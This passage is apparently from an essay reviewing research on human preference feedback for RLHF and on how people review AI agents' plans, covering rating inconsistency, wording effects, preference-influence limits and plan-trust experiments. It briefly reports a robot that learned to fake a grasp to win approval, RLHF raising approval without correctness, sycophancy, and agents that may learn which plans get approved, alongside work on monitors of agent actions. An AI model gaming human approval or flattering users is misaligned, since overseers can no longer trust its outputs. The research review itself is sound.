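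The single case in the last row doesn't mean that genuine preferences are rare, because the researchers looked only at cases where people had contradicted themselves, which excludes anyone with a firm opinion. They also inferred the categories from the content, without asking people what they had been thinking. Someone who rated a greeting 10 and then 100 may have had no preference, or may have misread the scale.

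The categories are still useful because each calls for a different remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would leave out non-attitudes or give them less weight, and would fix tasks that confuse people. For constructed preferences, they suggest asking more carefully and interpreting the answers with caution, but they wouldn't discard them altogether. If a person chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, they consider this a real but weak preference and accept that training on it can be defensible. The same person could fairly find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another, and both ratings would show something about what she values.

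They propose four checks on whether an answer reflects a stable preference:

- Ask the same question again later.
- Reword it without changing the meaning.
- Change the order of the options.
- Compare the answer with the person's answers to related questions.

These checks won't catch people who interpret the question differently but consistently. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting. Both will pass every check, and a developer who averages their answers will be combining answers to two different questions.

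The researchers applied the rewording check to a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words, and most people were fairly consistent on these pairs. They rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

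The less consistent people also rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results in one direction instead of cancelling out. But part of the pattern could come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whether or not her ratings are sensible. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether removing such people would produce a better reward model.

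### Changing what people say they prefer

If how people are asked to compare things affects their answers, developers could try to use this deliberately. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Then they asked the participants to compare short stretches of driving.

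Suppose one vehicle drives three squares away from the destination and picks up two coins, while another drives three squares towards it and finds none. The first has −1 point so far and the second has −3. But the first is six squares further from the destination than the second, so its driver made the worse decisions. The formula from the backflip experiment adds up the points within each clip, so it predicts people will choose the first vehicle 88% of the time. If people choose the second because it is going the right way, the reward model will be wrong about which squares are worth points.

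The researchers tried to get people to judge by points so far or by the quality of the decisions.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Judging by points so far | Judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number | 39 to 43 | clear shift | clear shift |
| Trained people to work it out | 10 | clear shift | clear shift |
| Trained people, then switched to a different game | 10 | clear shift | no clear shift |
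| Reworded the question | 9 | small shift | no clear shift |

The rewording was slight, with the comparison group seeing "Which path do you prefer?" and others seeing "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In another version of the game, where tunnels led to random places, a question designed to push people towards one way of judging pushed them significantly towards a different one. Developers can therefore influence how people judge by changing the wording, but may not be able to control the direction of the effect.

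Most of the changes gave better reward models, but training people to judge by points so far gave a worse one in the original game. The groups were also small, except for those who saw the numbers. The researchers say they changed how people expressed their preferences, not what they wanted. This is plausible here because they had told everyone what the vehicle was meant to do. When people compare two essays or two offices, nobody gives them scoring rules, so it would be much harder to tell whether they had changed what they want or only how they express it.

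The same choice of questions comes up when the manager reviews a half-finished move. If the consultant asks whether she likes the progress so far, she may praise the cheap furniture he has already bought. If he asks whether the move is on course, she may notice that he still hasn't ordered the internet line.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research showing that people sometimes override their own judgment when they know a system will learn from it, because they want to teach it the right norms. A developer may then learn what people think others should like.

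### Higher approval without better answers

In one of the 2017 experiments, people approved of a robot that was failing its task. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Training on human feedback raised people's approval of the answers without making the answers more correct. In 2026, Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia analysed how RLHF can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, when the people comparing answers are biased towards agreement.

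In cases like these, people can approve of a bad output without constructing a preference. The people watching the robot wanted it to hold the object and were mistaken about whether it did. Thick lines helped by making it easier to see whether the robot was holding the object. But if a chatbot's flattering answer leads someone to care more about being praised than about being right, showing her the answer more clearly won't reveal a mistake, because she now prefers the flattery.

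A consultant who has learned over the years which plans managers approve may never have meant to deceive anyone. He could have just noticed that they sign plans with glossy photographs and send back plans with a page of risks. A manager can check his plan for false claims, but she will find it harder to notice that he has stopped including that page.

### Measuring how much a system changes people

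Kanwal and Tran propose tracking how people's preferences change while they use an AI system, and limiting how much the system may change those preferences. This goes further than checking whether a recorded preference is stable. In their model, a person's preferences, their beliefs, and the state of the world all change over time, depending on what the system does and how it presents information.

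They suggest five constraints.

| Constraint | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | how much a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | how far the person later wishes things had gone differently |
| Bounded influence | how far her preferences move from where they would otherwise have been |
| Epistemic integrity | whether the factual errors behind her preferences increase |
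| Empowerment under uncertainty | how much control she keeps over her future when it's unclear what she wants |

Bounded influence relates most closely to the problem of constructed preferences. It compares the preferences a person is expected to have when she uses the system with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. It sets one limit on the gap at each moment and another on the total gap over time.

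Suppose an AI agent helps the manager over three meetings, and the weight she gives commuting is 0.05 higher after the first meeting than it would otherwise have been, 0.10 higher after the second, and 0.15 higher after the third. If the limit is 0.20 for the gap at any moment and 0.25 for the sum of the gaps, the agent stays within the first limit but breaks the second, because the gaps add up to 0.30.

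The sum counts a lasting change again at every meeting, so an agent that taught her something useful in March would gradually use up its allowance even if it never influenced her again. Kanwal and Tran say that preference change is natural and that they are concerned about large or rapid shifts, but this formula would also penalise a small, lasting one.

The baseline would also be difficult to find, because nobody can observe what the manager would have wanted without the agent. Researchers could randomly give some managers the agent and others a plain list of buildings, then compare the two groups. That would measure the agent's average influence, but not its influence on this particular manager.

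Reflective endorsement seems easier to measure, because someone can ask her in a year whether she is glad she moved. But the agent may have helped form the preferences she uses to answer. Choice blindness makes this worrying, since people can sincerely defend a choice they never made. A system could do well on later endorsement by making people content with whatever it gave them, so the proposal also needs the other constraints.

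Epistemic integrity is easier to check from outside. If the manager prefers the station building because she thinks the journey takes 20 minutes, someone can time the journey. Someone could partly check empowerment by reading the plan, for example to see whether the lease lets the firm leave after three years if she turns out to want something else.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal is theoretical, and they tested none of these measures. They leave open how to represent preferences, measure the distance between them, and set the limits. They also recognise that a limit on influence could protect preferences that come from addiction or discrimination, and that leaving these unchanged may not respect the person either. Someone therefore has to decide which changes are improvements before anyone can use the measurements to judge a system.

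## Reviewing plans in studies of idea selection and of AI agents

A manager can approve a bad plan for two reasons. She may miss a factual flaw, such as a removal date that falls after the lease ends. Or she may miss nothing but come to want what the plan offers while reading it. Checking the plan more carefully would help only with factual flaws.

Psychologists were studying how well people pick good proposals long before AI agents wrote any, starting with proposals from other people.

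### Choosing from a pile of ideas

If judging is easier than producing, people should be able to pick the best idea from a set. Brainstorming relies on this ability. Alex Osborn, the advertising man who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, told people to produce as many ideas as possible and criticise them later, because a larger set would contain more good ideas. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) supports this part of his reasoning, citing two studies in which the number of ideas people produced correlated strongly with the number of good ones (0.69 and 0.82).

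Suppose, as Rietzschel does, that one idea in 50 is excellent. Someone who produces 20 ideas has about a 33% chance of producing at least one excellent one, and someone who produces 100 has about an 87% chance. But the extra 80 ideas help only to the extent that the person can tell which ideas are excellent. If they pick one at random, their chance of picking an excellent one is 2% in both cases.

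People seem to be poor at selecting ideas. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, compared groups that brainstormed together with "nominal" groups, whose members worked alone before the researchers pooled their ideas. Half the groups produced ideas first and selected afterwards, and half did both at once. The nominal groups produced more ideas, but both kinds of group picked ideas little better than the average of those they had generated.

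This may be less bad than it sounds, because "better" depends on who is judging. Researchers in this field usually count an idea as good if judges rate it highly for both originality and feasibility. In a review, *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) report that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones when they select. Someone who has to carry out the idea soon might reasonably do the same. In *After the brainstorm*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2009) conclude from several experiments that producing creative ideas isn't enough and that the right selection criteria are essential. If the manager picks the most conventional of a consultant's six floor plans, she may have chosen badly, or she may never have wanted an original office.

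### Forecasting which circus acts will succeed

An audience provides a firmer standard than a panel of judges. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) had 339 circus professionals forecast how well new acts would do with audiences, then checked the forecasts against data from 13,248 audience members. Some of the professionals were creators, who devise acts, and others were managers.

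The creators forecast the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than the managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own acts. Their advantage also weakened if they'd had poor ideas that succeeded anyway, which may have taught them the wrong lesson. According to Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn’t your boss—it’s your co-workers*, the managers did no better than observers with no circus background.

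Berg's explanation is that creators spend more of their time on divergent thinking, or coming up with many different possibilities, which keeps them open to unfamiliar ones. A laboratory experiment supported this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* quotes him as concluding that people's forecasts of new ideas are likely to get worse, or at best stay the same, as they learn more about their field. The same article describes a 2011 study by Jennifer Mueller and colleagues, in which people became worse at recognising a creative idea when they faced an uncertain decision, even though most people say they like creativity.

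Berg advises against separating creators and managers completely (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2016). An office manager could follow this advice by sketching a floor plan or two herself before she judges a consultant's. She also has a reason to discount the consultant's enthusiasm for his own plan, even if he has designed many offices.

The comparison with offices is only partial. A circus manager predicts what other people will enjoy, and the audience can prove him wrong. The office manager makes similar predictions about her forty colleagues, but no audience can check her judgment of how much a shorter commute is worth to her. Berg measured the accuracy of forecasts, so his results don't show whether seeing an act changed what anyone wanted from a circus.

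### An AI agent's plans for six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied an arrangement that many AI agents now use, in which the agent writes a plan and a person reviews it before the agent acts. The 248 participants, recruited online, worked through six tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting an alarm, booking flights, and planning a trip to Japan. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan, turned each main step into a single action, and carried out the actions in a simulation.

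The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. They also varied whether participants could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent came to it, or only received the result. The combinations made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. In the currency task, for example, the agent had to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The flawed plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it would leave one out. The participants' tutorial had covered this rule.

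Every participant answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5 and combined the grades with the answers into a measure they call *calibrated trust*. A person scores 1 for trusting a plan graded 5 or for distrusting a plan with a lower grade, and 0 otherwise. A group's average is therefore the share of its answers that were right.

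The table gives a range where the groups differed. The last column covers only the group that could neither edit the plan nor step in later.

| Task | Grade as drafted | Grade after editing | Calibrated trust | Correct result with no user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0.11–0.27 | 0% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.11–0.21 | 78% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 0.03–0.10 | 44% |
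| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 0.80–0.97 | 95% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 0.82–0.90 | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 0.75–0.85 | 6% |

People seem to have trusted nearly every plan, which would make them look very good at judging the sound plans and very bad at judging the flawed ones. Someone who said yes to all six original plans without reading them would score 0 on the three flawed plans and 1 on the three sound ones, and so average 0.50. The four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51. The published figures imply that people who couldn't edit trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and about 87% of the sound ones.

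The measure is harsh in places, though. The credit card plan counted as flawed, yet when nobody intervened, the agent carried it out correctly 78% of the time. In that group, 79% of people trusted the plan, which seems about right. The trip plan received the top score, but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary, so most people who trusted the plan were disappointed. Calibrated trust measures whether people noticed defects in the written plan, which is only part of predicting what will happen. The currency plan is the clearest failure, because it never worked unless someone edited it, and at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

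### What people did when they could edit

Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and they deleted steps 394 times, but their changes bore little relation to the plans' flaws. Editing improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4, though the agent still completed both transactions only 10% to 13% of the time. It did not improve the other two flawed plans, and it made all three sound plans slightly worse. For the alarm, correct results fell from 89–95% without editing to 75–82% with it. He and colleagues had also excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans each, so editing may have done slightly more harm than these figures show.

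People often leave defaults unchanged, and one participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required, and He and colleagues think this made them convincing even when they were wrong.

Stepping in during execution helped more in one task. Only 3% to 6% of the trips were correct when the agent chose the itinerary by itself, compared with 22% to 23% when people could check its choice. People could see the itinerary itself instead of having to imagine what a step in the plan would lead to. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results. People who were involved found the work more demanding and felt less confident, though lower confidence may have been appropriate given how often the agent failed.

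The participants had little reason to be careful, since they earned an extra 5p for each high-quality plan and each correct result, and none of their own money or holidays were at stake. Someone exchanging her own 10,000 euros would probably read the plan more carefully. All three flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of the task's subject.

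GPT-3.5-turbo is now several generations old. A current model would probably not merge two currency transactions into one step, and its plans should contain fewer flaws of this kind. That helps the manager because she has fewer flaws to miss, but it doesn't make her a better reviewer. If 19 plans in a row are sound, she may read the twentieth less carefully than the participants in He's study read their six.

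Agents also take on longer jobs now, and make many decisions after someone has approved the plan. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test for AI monitors, which search an agent's work for decisions that a person ought to check. The test draws partly on real programming sessions in which users later objected to something an agent had done. In one example, an agent tidying up at the end of a session risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. A good monitor could show the manager where to look, but she would still have to judge what she found.

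### What an approval rate can show

The developer of an agent can easily count how often users approve what it proposes. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the proposals were good. Suppose that 90% of an agent's plans are sound, and three managers review a large number of them:

- One catches every bad plan and approves all the others, so she approves 90%.
- Another signs everything, so she approves 100%.
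- The third approves 87% of the sound plans and 87% of the bad ones, as He's participants did, so she approves 87%.

The third manager's approval doesn't indicate whether a plan is sound, even though she has the lowest approval rate and might seem the most careful. The developer could detect this by including some plans with known flaws and comparing how often she approves those and the others. A high approval rate could also mean that the agent is very good, or that it has learned which plans get approved.

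### A puzzle that people could check for themselves

People did better in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Thirty participants judged plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. Some plans came from a classical planner, a program that searches for the shortest correct sequence of moves, and these were always right. The others came from GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of them to be wrong.

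Each participant saw two plans from the classical planner and two from each of three versions of the GPT-4o planner. One version gave only the plan, and another added an explanation of why the plan was right or wrong. In the third, the participant chose one of two steps, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there.

| Planner | Plans that people judged correctly | Trust after the session's feedback or revision, out of 7 |
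|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 88% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 76% | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o, with rewriting | 69% | 4.5 |

For the classical planner and plain GPT-4o, people accepted or rejected each plan before learning whether it was correct. Guessing would have been right half the time, so their 76% accuracy shows some skill. They also trusted the classical planner more than plain GPT-4o before learning whether each plan was correct (5.7 against 4.0), though by the second plan of each pair they already knew whether the first was correct.

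The puzzle is easier to check than a currency exchange because everything the reviewer needs is on the page. She can follow the robot from room to room, and if the plan has it leaving room 1 when it is in room 3, the plan is wrong. Parts of a plan for an office move can be checked the same way. The manager can see that the movers are due on the 12th, two days before the keys. But she can't tell from the plan whether the lift can take the server cabinets.

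People judged 88% of GPT-4o's plans correctly with explanations and 76% without them, a statistically reliable difference. This is weak evidence that explanations help people find flaws, because in the version with explanations, people learned whether the plan was right before they accepted or rejected it. It's odd that they still misjudged 12% of the plans.

The rewriting result would be more worrying if it held up. People trusted the planner with rewriting slightly more than the plain version and judged its plans slightly less accurately, although the same model had done the rewriting. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has had its mistakes removed. With 30 participants, both differences could easily be chance. A manager who has sent a plan back still has reason to read the new version as carefully as the old one.

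### Making reviewers stop and think

If reviewers trust plans too readily, one remedy is to make them think before they can continue. Researchers call a device that does this, such as a pilot's checklist, a *cognitive forcing function*. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested several on people reviewing AI plans. Earlier researchers had mostly studied single recommendations.

Their 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of writing and the plans behind them, all prepared in advance with GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the writing. The plan for analysing product reviews had an unsuitable step, the one for reorganising meeting minutes lacked a necessary step, and the one for summarising a news article had several irrelevant steps.

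Participants rated how ready the work was, did whatever their group had to do, rated it again and wrote feedback. The groups differed only in the middle part:

- The *assumptions* group chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed in proposing it.
- The *what-if* group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A combined group did both.
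- The control group clicked a button marked "Proceed".

The researchers then checked whether each person's feedback had identified the planted error. People in the assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and people in the what-if group most often, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance. But neither group differed reliably from the people who had only clicked "Proceed", so the assumptions prompt could look effective only because the what-if prompt made people more likely to accept flawed work.

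A second analysis in the paper, which allows for differences between participants and tasks, gives accuracy as 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. This reverses the main result for the two prompts, yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. The second analysis may have predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. That would also explain why people appear to do better on the tasks with planted errors in this analysis but worse in the main results. If so, the assumptions prompt cut mistakes from 52% to 33%, a useful improvement. However, the difference from the control group was statistically reliable in one of the paper's tests but not in a stricter one. It would be premature to build the prompt into every agent on this evidence.

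Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which prompts reduced overreliance. Participants rated the combined prompts as more helpful than either prompt alone, but the combination didn't reliably reduce overreliance. The assumptions group changed their readiness ratings most often, but a changed rating can be worse than the original. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and others in which the prompts that most reduced overreliance on single AI recommendations often frustrated people.

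GPT-4o had also written the multiple-choice answers about its assumptions, so they could leave out something important, although people could enter their own answers.

### Coming to want what the plan offers

The studies by He, Ghosh and Chen all measured whether people missed flaws in a plan. They couldn't measure whether people came to want what the plan offered, because they gave everyone the goals. A participant who accepted the wrong itinerary for Japan had made a mistake, since the instructions said where the traveller wanted to go. If she were planning her own holiday and approved an itinerary without the deer park at Nara, a researcher couldn't tell from her approval whether she had overlooked the omission or had read about an extra day in Kyoto and decided she preferred it.

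Rietzschel and his colleagues compared people's selections with standards of originality and feasibility, and Berg compared forecasts with an audience's reactions. Neither comparison shows whether the proposals changed the preferences of the people judging them.

Ghosh and colleagues found a closer example when they interviewed 12 other people. One interviewee, while looking for assumptions, noticed that the AI's plan favoured one group of stakeholders over another, which the task hadn't called for. The plan contained no factual errors, but the AI had set a priority that the reviewer might otherwise have adopted without noticing. The main experiment could not count this because it scored only the planted errors.

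Reviewers might resist such priorities better if they worked out their own view before seeing the draft. Bond and colleagues recommend this order for listing objectives. Ghosh and colleagues cite related work on programming by Majeed Kazemitabaar and others, in which learners had to reason through a problem step by step before an AI revealed its code. Of the techniques compared, this one kept learners most engaged, and it helped prevent passive copying. But the problems had correct answers, so the result is more relevant to catching errors than to keeping one's own preferences. Without prompting, only 5 of the 12 people interviewed read the source material before asking the AI for a plan.

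A direct test would need people with goals of their own, such as a holiday they are going to take. Researchers could prepare two itineraries for each person, one packed with sights and one leisurely, and check both for factual errors. They would then show each person one at random. Half the participants would write down what they wanted before seeing it, and the other half afterwards. A week later, everyone would see both itineraries and choose one to book.

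If people tended to book whichever itinerary they had seen first, the draft would have influenced their choice, and a missed flaw couldn't explain that tendency. If this happened less among the people who wrote first, writing first would seem to protect them, though it might also just make them stubborn. One person grading AI outputs for Shankar and colleagues gave bad grades to stay consistent with earlier ones, and a traveller might likewise book the leisurely trip only because she had written "relaxing" the week before.
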